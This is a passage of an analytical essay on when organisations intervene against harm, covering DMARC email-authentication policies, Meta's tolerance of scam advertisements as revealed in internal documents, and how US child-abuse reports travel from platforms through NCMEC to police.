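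The last two rows are not directly comparable. Länge and colleagues counted a domain as unprotected if its owner had left subdomains at "none", since a forger can then invent an address such as support.example.com. This stricter rule may explain part of the apparent jump in blocking between 2025 and 2026. Even on Chenard's more generous count, only about 37% of all popular domains, including those with no record, are set to have forged mail blocked or sent to spam.

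DMARC adoption and enforcement are lower among less popular domains. DMARCguard, a vendor, scanned 5.5 million domains in 2026 and found that 30.4% had a DMARC record and 12.8% had a policy of quarantine or rejection.

### Why owners only watch

A domain owner that switches to "reject" risks losing its own mail. Most organisations send email through more systems than their IT staff remember. One outside firm may send the payslips and another the invoices, while an old server in a branch office sends appointment reminders. If any of these lacks a valid, aligned SPF or DKIM result, its mail will fail DMARC as a forgery would. According to the standard, an owner may need many months of reports to be sure it has found every sender.

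For email, a wrong stop in the threshold formula means losing a legitimate message, such as an invoice or payslip. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) examined why email administrators were slow to adopt these checks and found that their biggest concern was rejecting legitimate mail.

Some failures are outside the domain owner's control. When a university forwards a graduate's mail to a personal account, the message arrives from the university's machine, which is not on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but mailing lists often break it by adding a footer or a subject-line tag.

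In April 2014, Yahoo set yahoo.com to "reject". When Yahoo users posted to mailing lists, other subscribers' mail servers refused their messages. List software tends to treat repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address is dead, so it could remove people who did not use Yahoo. Yahoo's decision protected people from forged Yahoo mail, but list operators and subscribers elsewhere bore much of the disruption.

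Mailing lists have since adapted, mostly by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with their own. The standard still advises against "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists, and tells receiving servers not to refuse a message because of that policy alone. According to the standard, however, few receivers take such precautions. A university may therefore be right to stay below "reject", but a company that sends only receipts and password resets has much less reason to do so.

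The benefits of blocking go largely to other people. A forged invoice from example.com harms whoever pays it, and the owner of example.com may never hear of it. Blocking does help protect the owner's reputation, since customers may blame the company whose name they saw, but if it stops a legitimate sales email, the owner loses money directly. In a 2025 talk, Koga, an engineer at the Japanese internet company IIJ, listed the reasons owners stay at p=none. Some have no motive to change because nothing has gone wrong yet, and some are afraid or do not understand the setting. Others are still sorting out their systems, and only this group is clearly moving toward blocking.

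### Whether monitoring leads to blocking

Defenders of p=none are right that it was designed as a sensible first stage. The standard defines "monitoring mode" as p=none with the owner receiving reports, and recommends starting there. It also recommends that owners who might host mailing-list users spend at least a month at "none" and then an equally long period at "quarantine" before considering "reject". If most owners followed this path, a large group at p=none would not be a concern, because its members would keep changing.

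Most domains that only monitor their mail continue to do so. In April 2025, 19,625 of the domains that Länge and colleagues tracked were receiving reports but giving recipients no protection. By December, 1,257 of these had moved to settings that at least quarantined all failing mail, and another 968 had moved to full rejection, a total of 11% in eight months. At that rate, half of the original group would still be monitoring after almost four years.

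That calculation probably makes owners look slower than they are. A snapshot is much more likely to catch a domain that monitors for five years before blocking than one that monitors for three months, so it contains too many slow movers. Domains that began monitoring during the study give a fairer but shorter test. Of the 1,281 that went from no record to monitoring with reports, 984 made no further change before the study ended, though some had only a few weeks to do so.

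The first-stage defence fails completely for domains that receive no reports. In April 2025, 8,508 of the 28,133 unprotected domains had no reporting address. Their owners could not learn which legitimate senders were failing, and they had not asked anyone to block forgeries. Some listed addresses cannot receive reports. Hureau, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofed Emails*, found DMARC records containing email addresses at 9,121 domain names that nobody had registered. A stranger could register one of those names and collect the reports.

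A few owners try blocking and then stop. Länge and colleagues found 185 domains that went from no record to quarantine with reports and back to no record, and they suspect that too many false positives were the reason. That is plausible, but their "no record" category also includes domains they temporarily could not reach, so some of the apparent reversals may be network faults.

Quarantine is more useful than they suggest, because a recipient can retrieve a genuine invoice from the spam folder. That makes it a partly reversible intervention. Their objection is that a recipient can also open a forged message there, so they see no real advantage over rejection. Until recently, domain owners could also apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages and raise it gradually, much like CrowdStrike's staged rollout. The new standard has dropped that option.

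### A mandate to block and a mandate to publish

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC. *BOD 18-01*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave them 90 days to publish a record with at least p=none and a reporting address, and one year to reach "reject" on all their main domains and every machine that sent mail. Agencies had to file progress reports every 30 days, and the department ran its own scans to check them. The directive also began with monitoring, but it set a deadline for moving to blocking.

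Adoption rose quickly. The email security company Agari counted DMARC at 34% of agencies in November 2017, 47% in December and 81% later, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. An agency can adopt DMARC without reaching "reject", but Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, puts adherence to the directive at over 99% of the federal civilian branch. That figure is second-hand and may not be exact, but it is far higher than the share of popular domains generally that had "reject" fully in force in April 2025, which was about 15%.

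Federal agencies also had forwarded mail, old mailing lists and forgotten senders. CISA warned them that DMARC could hinder their email if they deployed it carelessly. If nearly all of them reached "reject", the engineering was difficult but feasible within about a year. But no figures show how much legitimate mail they lost along the way, and the directive was a clear success only if that loss was small.

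Google and Yahoo announced a weaker requirement in October 2023. Starting in 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to either provider's users would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. A DMARC policy of p=none was enough, and the companies recommended but did not require a reporting address. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025.

This mandate reached far more organisations. Red Sift's *Where are we now?* (2024) counted nearly 800,000 additional DMARC records by 1 March 2024. A year after the rules took effect, Lemos's *Google’s DMARC Push Pays Off, but Email Security Challenges Remain* reported that new records were appearing twice as fast as before. Many of the same email threats were still getting through.

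Its effect on blocking is harder to measure. Among the 4,069 domains that gained a valid record during the 2025 study, 31% began with no protection and no reports. Länge and colleagues could find only one advantage in that setting, which was that it might satisfy the big mail providers, so the minimum requirement seems to have led many domains to publish minimal records. Another 31% began by monitoring with reports, and most of the rest went straight to quarantine or rejection.

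Yet blocking has grown too. Almost 75% of DMARC records were set to take no action in a 2021 study that Länge and colleagues cite, compared with about half in their own study. The samples differ, and no one has followed the same domains from before the Google and Yahoo rules to well after them, so it is unclear how much of this growth the rules caused. The rules could still lead to more blocking later, since a domain owner needs a record before it can block anything, and most domains that reached full rejection during the study had started with a weaker record.

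The department could give agencies orders, while Google could only refuse a company's mail. Refusing mail that its users wanted would annoy them, and the providers began with what Proofpoint, an email security company, calls "soft enforcement" to avoid blocking legitimate messages. Google did not tighten enforcement until November 2025. Requiring "reject" would have multiplied the risk of blocking legitimate mail and would have been wrong for many universities and clubs.

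Chile's cybersecurity law, which sets no such requirement, offers a rough comparison. It took effect in January 2025, and the government named 915 operators of vital services that December. A few months later, Mellafe found faulty email authentication at 84% of them, though they had had little time to respond. Mellafe proposes a staged order modelled on the American one. Koga expects Google to require at least quarantine next, which would set a similar deadline to move beyond monitoring for companies that no government has ordered to block.

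## Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns money from the scam advertisements it shows, whereas a company that leaves its email domain at p=none earns nothing from the forgeries that get through. Meta also runs the auctions in which advertisers buy space, the fraud-detection software and the system that closes accounts. It can block an ad without anyone else's consent, so its record is a good test of whether incentives alone can deter an organisation from intervening when it has the means.

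### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

On 6 November 2025, Reuters published the first of several stories based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. An ad seen by 20,000 people counts 20,000 times in that figure. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, according to another document. Meta also projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

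Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when that estimate reached 95%. Meta let likely scammers below that level keep advertising but charged them more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". Meta would then sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one.

Meta gave big advertisers more chances than small ones. It blocked small advertisers only after flagging them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes. An honest business could be flagged several times by mistake, because a filter that wrongly flags one of its ads will probably flag the next, but mistakes are a less believable explanation for 500 strikes.

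In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed several of the conclusions and said the documents gave "a selective view".

| Reported from the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads |
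| Enforcement could cost no more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Suspected scammers paid higher prices | The aim was to make them less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and so, slightly, did total ad revenue |
| Leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to | This is not company policy |

Stone did not provide a corrected estimate. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that a few months later, Meta's security policy manager Rima Amin told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue. That is $5–7 billion, close to the internal figure for higher-risk scam ads. Meta is therefore right that the 10% headline overstates its income from scams, but its own estimate is still very large. If scams brought in the same share in early 2025, a $135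 million limit would have let the team block only about 4–5% of that income, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser.

Stone said Meta had also removed more than 134 million scam ads by November 2025. Meta (2026) later put the full-year total at over 159 million, 92% of them removed before anyone had reported them. The company also took down 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

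The 92% covers only the ads that Meta removed, not those it missed, and outsiders were still finding many. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group, estimates that its reports of fraudulent Facebook pages under EU rules led to the removal of about 5.9 million ads in 2025 (SecurityBrief UK, *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports*, 2026). The fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, although people may also stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudsters messaging users.

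### The costs behind a 95% threshold

An intervention threshold of 95% makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as banning a scammer prevents, because C / (C + H) = 0.95 gives C = 19H. In Elkan's example of a $1,000 card payment, by contrast, missing a fraud costs about 25 times as much as wrongly refusing a customer. The bank loses its own money when it misses a fraud, but Meta's users bear the losses when Meta fails to stop a scammer.

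If everyone's losses count, a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to justify for an average advertiser. Scammers who spend $1,000 on ads must on average take more than $1,000 from their victims, or they would lose money. For the ratio to be justified, wrongly banning an honest business with the same budget would have to do more than $19,000 of damage. This is possible, since a small shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook might not survive a permanent ban. There are no public figures on how many honest advertisers Meta bans or what the bans cost them, so the defence that wrong bans do real harm deserves to be taken seriously.

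The defence is much weaker for milder measures. Meta could have paused suspicious accounts until the advertisers proved their identity. A firm that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta that each check would cost at least $20. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam ads by as much as 29%. If an unchecked scammer would take $1,000 and a check prevents 29% of that, a $20 check would on average prevent more loss than it costs once the chance of fraud passes about 7%. This estimate doesn't include the loss of honest advertisers who would find the check annoying and leave, but 7% is far below the 95% threshold.

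A penalty bid is also milder than a ban, and some response to a 70% suspicion of fraud is better than none. But it may deter the wrong advertisers, because a fraudster who ships no goods can often afford a higher price than an honest shop with thin margins. Meta keeps the extra money from both.

Meta could also argue that a ban prevents little, because a banned scammer can open a new account with a name and a birthdate. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) similarly says that scam compounds in Southeast Asia tend to reappear in new countries after a crackdown. A low H does justify a high threshold, but bans were easy to evade partly because Meta had decided not to check most advertisers' identities.

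Scams were also common enough that most alarms could be correct. If 3% of advertisers were scammers, about 97% of flags from the hypothetical detector in the first section would be correct, instead of 1%. Real fraud detectors are less accurate because scammers adapt to them, but Meta's problem was still far easier than finding a rare intrusion in a network's logs.

The threshold formula leaves out the cost of stopping something harmful. Banning a scammer costs Meta money because the scammer stops buying ads. Let R be the revenue Meta loses by banning an advertiser, honest or not, and let h be what a scammer's continued presence would cost Meta in fines and departing users. Banning is profitable when ph is greater than R, so Meta's private threshold is R/h. A 95% threshold implies that h is about $1,053 for every $1,000 of lost advertising revenue. If h is less than R, a ban loses Meta money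 even when the advertiser is certain to be a scammer.

The Reuters stories don't show that Meta chose 95% this way. But the manager who oversaw the 0.15% limit noted that it covered revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking "benign" ones by mistake. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement over them would cost.

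### Crackdowns in China and Taiwan

Chinese companies cannot use Facebook to reach people at home, but they spent more than $18 billion in 2024 advertising to people abroad on Meta's platforms. Meta calculated that 19% of that money came from scams and other banned ads. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what one document called a strategy "pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against such ads everywhere, including in China.

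Meta also protected some advertisers from its own software. It sold most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, and when the software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives". Horwitz tested this with ads that promised a 10% weekly return. In an early test without an agency, Meta's systems shut down a flagged ad immediately. When he bought space through resellers of the protected accounts, his ads reached more than 20,000 people in a week. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the software flagged the later ads, so the comparison is only suggestive.

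In May 2025, staff discussed 800 Chinese accounts they had found running $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly under agency protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in only $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

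Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify every advertiser, and its regulators told Meta that it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. The drop cannot all be credited to verification, because the ministry had also built its own system for scanning Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report them. Meta's tests, which found a drop of up to 29%, are a better guide to the effect of verification alone.

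Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's advertising system showed the blocked ads more often. This also recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff concluded that verification would have to be worldwide to avoid this. According to the documents, Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks, but doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and might reduce revenue by another 4.8%, or roughly $8 billion a year. With email, owners needed months to find all their legitimate senders, whereas Meta could have acted much sooner and held back mainly because of money.

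Gaps in Meta's rules, as well as its incentives, let scams through. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off designer clothes, which violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Perez would call this a missing trigger, because nobody had defined such ads as something to stop. Meta could rewrite its rules, but it had less reason to do so while the ads were profitable.

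### Where removal is automatic

Meta readily removes large amounts of other material. In the first quarter of 2025, it acted on 366 million pieces of spam and 1 billion fake accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month, often without a recent complaint, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. Meta earns no advertising fee from an ordinary spam post, and deleting a legitimate post by mistake usually wastes only a little of its author's time.

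Matching is easier still. Once a person has judged an image illegal, as with known pictures of child abuse, software can compare its digital fingerprint with that of each new upload. A match leaves very little doubt and the image does severe harm, so blocking the upload is justified under almost any plausible estimate of the harm from a mistaken block. A new scam ad matches nothing on file, so the software has to estimate how likely it is to be a scam.

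The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision in a public database. The live front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3.8 billion such explanations from 367 platforms over six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. That percentage depends on how companies label their decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined entries from the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, even though Meta's own reports to the EU described extensive automation. The true share may therefore be well above 43%.

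Facebook reported that its automated systems caught only 52% of violations in the EU, and that 96% of what they flagged broke the rules. YouTube reported catching 99.96% of violating ads with the same 96% accuracy, but only 0.15% of violations in ordinary videos and comments. That last rate is so low that the companies are probably measuring different things, so these numbers are not evidence that YouTube is better than Meta at finding scams.

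Automatic removal makes many mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the company's "enforcement precision", the percentage of its removals that were correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. If Meta had removed only posts that were at least 95% certain to break its rules, and its estimates were accurate, average precision would have been above 95%. Meta apparently removed many ordinary posts on weaker evidence than it required before banning an advertiser. Losing a post is usually less serious than losing an account, which justifies some of the difference. But people who post for free also have less influence over Meta's revenue than advertisers who pay.

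### Fewer removals after January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta had been removing too much content. Its filters would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would also need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Fraud remained a priority, so this change cannot explain Meta's leniency towards scam ads.

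Removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals of bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. By the middle of 2025, Meta had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) found little change in how common harmful posts were in most categories. The old filters would have been worth their mistakes if such posts had become much more common without them. Bullying did rise on Facebook, as did nudity and violence on both platforms, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers labelled samples.

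This suggests, but does not prove, that many of the earlier removals had done little good. Meta measured the results itself and had also dropped some of its rules on immigration and gender, so posts that once counted as violations no longer did. Still, over-removal is clearly a real problem. Users in the EU have overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years under the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Even with the higher thresholds, Meta estimated that about one removal in ten was wrong. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, faster than any human reviewer could have done.

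### Lawsuits and verification in 2026

The Reuters stories led to a series of lawsuits against Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, after Santa Clara County in California had filed a similar case. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped scammers design and target ads, and let the ads continue because they were profitable. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta sued over crypto fraud* that three users who lost money to cryptocurrency scams made a similar allegation in a class action.

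The allegation about design and targeting matters because Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. A company that helps create an ad may lose that protection. Meta relies on Section 230 in a case brought by the Consumer Federation of America, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In another case, it argues that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Nobody could stop every scam, but the documents raise the narrower question of why Meta kept doing business with advertisers it already suspected.

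The largest financial threat comes from the EU. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or to take effective measures against them. It suggested advertiser verification, easier reporting and better training for human reviewers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's staff had expected $1 billion in penalties, and the company earned $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads. The Commission could impose far less than the maximum, but a fine close to it would make tolerating those ads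 unprofitable even by Meta's internal calculation.

Meta has begun to adopt advertiser verification, which it once resisted. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025. Meta aims for 90% by the end of 2026, leaving out only low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as many problematic ads as verified ones. If that ratio held everywhere for each dollar spent, raising the verified share of revenue from 55% to 90% would reduce problematic advertising by about a quarter. The reduction could be larger if Meta leaves out only low-risk businesses, or smaller if scammers get better at forging identity documents, which some in China already do with AI.

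## Reports of child abuse material and the capacity to investigate them

Meta can delete a picture of child abuse and close the account that posted it without anyone's consent, but this does not protect the child in the picture, and only the police can arrest the abuser. In the United States, companies send what they find to the CyberTipline, a reporting system that the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) set up in 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the system received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

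### From a platform to a police officer

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, traced these reports from the platforms to the police. The researchers interviewed 66 people, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight people with experience in US law enforcement. They spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters.

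Suppose a man uploads an abusive image to a social network, whose software matches it to a known image. The company deletes it, suspends his account and files a report. One of the most useful details in the report is the internet address he uploaded it from, because police can ask his internet provider who was using it. One platform at first reported only the addresses from which users had logged in, which are less helpful, and other platforms leave important fields blank. Sometimes executives will not assign engineers to automate the reports, and sometimes the employee who knew what police needed has left. Small companies may also find far more matches than they can review. One turned on a matching tool and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its moderators for eight months.

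NCMEC then tries to work out where the uploader and the child are. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads from outside the United States, and it passes these reports to police abroad. Most reports that it can trace to a particular state go to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which coordinate local police. More than 10% of company reports in 2025 gave no usable location, and NCMEC can only make such reports available to federal agencies.

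The task force investigates the report, passes it to a local police department or closes it. An officer may need one warrant to open the image, a subpoena to identify the uploader and another warrant to search his account. An employee of a nonprofit told Grossman and colleagues that a platform can detect, report and suspend in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* says that platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days at the time, and that they had often deleted it before police asked for it.

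### A duty to report but not to search

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a platform to report apparent child abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible" once it actually knows about it. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity. It also increased the time platforms must preserve the contents of their reports from 90 days to a year, and raised the fines for knowingly and willfully failing to report. For platforms with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is now $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

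The law leaves the contents of a report to the platform's "sole discretion". A company therefore complies even if it sends a picture with no name, address or time, and the section sets no penalty for sending too many reports.

This makes over-reporting the safe choice. As an invented example, suppose an unnecessary report costs a large platform $1 to file, and one missed report in a thousand leads to an $850,000 fine. By the threshold formula, the platform should report anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. This incentive is the reverse of the one Meta had with scam ads. The platform risks a fine if it doesn't report, while the police bear most of the burden of a false positive.

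The law does not require platforms to search for abuse material, so a platform can also avoid most of the duty to report by not looking. Apple sent 267 reports in 2023 and Facebook sent 17.8 million. The difference probably reflects how hard each company looked more than how much material its services carried.

Congress has a constitutional reason for not requiring platforms to search. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches private messages, but it does not bind a company that searches its own service voluntarily. If the law ordered platforms to search, courts could treat them as agents of the government and throw out the evidence, making convictions harder.

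The same amendment limits what happens after a report. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Ackerman* that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. In 2021 another court ruled in *United States v. Wilson* that investigators need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the platform has opened it. Two other appeals courts had let police open such a file without a warrant if it matched an image that platform staff had already confirmed as abuse. As of 2024 the Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement.

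NCMEC responded by opening files only if the platform says that a person has viewed them or that they were public. Many platforms prefer not to make employees look at known abuse images again, which is humane and saves time. But the reports they send automatically may then have to wait for a warrant, even when the match leaves little doubt about what the file shows. The *Ackerman* court expected police to get such warrants easily. That may be true of any single case, but each warrant still takes time, and a task force may need hundreds of them.

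NCMEC is also reluctant to give platforms written advice on what to report, because a court might decide that the advice made them government agents. Grossman and colleagues suggest that another nonprofit publish a list of the most useful report fields. This would cost very little and would help small platforms most, because they get less regular feedback from NCMEC than large ones do.

### Reports that look the same

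Grossman and colleagues concluded from their interviews that volume was only part of the difficulty. Officers may also be unable to tell from the reports which case to pursue first. For example, two reports may each be about a person who uploaded a single image, but one investigation leads nowhere while the other finds that the uploader is abusing a child.

Viral images make reports harder to investigate. People share some illegal pictures as jokes or out of outrage, and platforms must still report them. The reporting form has a box for marking a suspected meme, but platforms often leave it unticked. If no employee has viewed the file either, an officer may have to get a warrant to open it before learning that it is a meme.

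The study provides better evidence of how reports stall than of how often they do. Only about a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk, and nearly all the US officers among them specialised in crimes against children. The researchers suspect that less experienced officers would have described worse problems. Nobody knows how many reports would uncover ongoing abuse if police investigated them all.

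Figures from 2025 support the complaint about quality. Police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some of those reports concerned users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be children. The software may have been right, but judges would not authorise requests for records because the reports did not explain its estimates, according to a letter that Meta (2026) sent to Senator Chuck Grassley. Meta has since added an explanation and at least 30 messages from the conversation to such reports.

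Grassley asked NCMEC about poor reports in March 2026. NCMEC replied that millions lacked basic information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies the next month. NCMEC later wrote that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). If a few months of public pressure could bring about that improvement, the companies probably had many of the missing details all along but lacked a reason to include them.

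### Fewer reports in total, more for American police

| Year | Reports | What affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 million | |
| 2017 | 10.2 million | |
| 2020 | 21.8 million | |
| 2023 | 36.2 million | Platforms reported each copy of a viral image separately |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | Meta began bundling copies of viral images. The REPORT Act widened the duty in May |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | First full year of the wider duty. Amazon sent 1.1 million reports about AI training data |

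Meta, the largest source of reports, had begun to combine many copies of a viral image or meme into one report, and it told Grassley that this contributed significantly to the fall in reports in 2024. The fall therefore does not mean that abuse became rarer, and Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, relays a similar caution from NCMEC. Enticement reports rose 158% in 2025 and trafficking reports rose 323%, partly because platforms now had to make them, so these increases do not show that the crimes grew at the same rate.

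Bundling seems to have removed a lot of useless work. NCMEC considered 49% of reports actionable in 2022. In 2025 it classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which usually contain enough for police to act on, and 4.5 million as informational. These figures add up to more than the year's total, so an exact percentage can't be calculated from them, but they suggest a considerable improvement.

American police still have more reports to read. The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, and NCMEC traced 1.9 million to individual US states in 2025. The two counts may differ slightly in what they include, but the number of reports for American police appears to have roughly doubled while the worldwide total fell by 41%.

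Some of the increase came from a coding error at NCMEC, according to Meta. In September 2025, the two organizations created a category for reports of less serious sexual messages to children, which NCMEC was supposed to file for information only. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that NCMEC was still sending these reports straight to the task forces. Fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%. Meta gave this account while defending itself against NCMEC's criticism, though it also admitted that it had sent police large numbers of duplicate reports in mid-2025.

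In the 2023 financial year, the task forces shared $40.8 million in federal funding, or about $45 for each report they received. This also had to cover training and investigations that began without a report, although state and local police forces spend their own money too. Congress renewed the programme in December 2025, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Colleagues’ Bill to Combat Child Exploitation Signed into Law* (2025). LegisTrack's summary of the bill lists funding of $70 million for 2026, rising to $90 million for 2028. Even if Congress provides the full $70 million, that is only about $37 per report when spread over 1.9 million reports. The House version would also protect task forces from some lawsuits over which reports they put first, according to LegisTrack's *PROTECT Our Children Reauthorization Act of 2025*, which implies that legislators expect some reports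 to wait.

An estimated 5% of task force reports lead to an arrest, according to testimony to Congress, or 7.6%, according to an officer who spoke to the Stanford researchers. Neither figure is an official count. Hundreds of reports may concern the same person, so police may catch a larger share of offenders than these percentages suggest. Some reports, such as those about a meme, should not lead to an arrest.

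### Whether more reports save more children

Many of the people Grossman and colleagues interviewed, including some of the system's critics, defended it strongly. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022, or about one in 26, led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. If police spent $1,000 on each report, they would spend about $26,000 per child, which most people would consider well worth it. The estimate covers only one state and the $1,000 is hypothetical, but the harm is so severe that investigating is worthwhile even if most reports lead nowhere, though police cannot investigate them all.

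Whether extra reports help depends on triage. A task force might receive 10,000 reports, of which 4% would lead to a child in danger, and have time to investigate 1,000. If it cannot tell which ones would lead to a child, it will find about 40 children. If platforms then send another 5,000 reports, of which 1% would lead to a child, the overall share falls to 3%, and the same 1,000 investigations find about 30 children, even though the new reports contain 50 real cases. With perfect triage, the extra reports would do no harm, because officers could put the weak ones aside.

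Real triage lies somewhere in between. NCMEC picked out more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, which gives officers some guidance in choosing what to investigate. A report that nobody investigates can also be useful later, if a second report about the same person reveals a pattern. NCMEC adds the digital fingerprints of confirmed images to a list that platforms can use to block new copies. Platforms take an average of 2.6 days to remove an image after NCMEC asks them to.

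Platforms should therefore keep reporting, but one detailed report is far more useful than several bare ones. More money for the task forces would also help. NCMEC would benefit from better software for linking reports about the same offender, though technology companies often hire away its staff.

### AI-generated images

Grossman and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI-generated abuse images would make the CyberTipline's problems much worse. According to NCMEC, reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. Those images were not necessarily AI-generated, and the reports gave police no usable information about an offender or victim.

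NCMEC's *Generative AI* now puts the number of AI-linked reports for 2025 at more than 400,000, apparently excluding Amazon's. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that many of these do not establish what part AI played. About 182,000, less than 1% of all reports in 2025, involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. AI had therefore not yet overwhelmed the system by volume, though platforms may fail to recognise some AI images.

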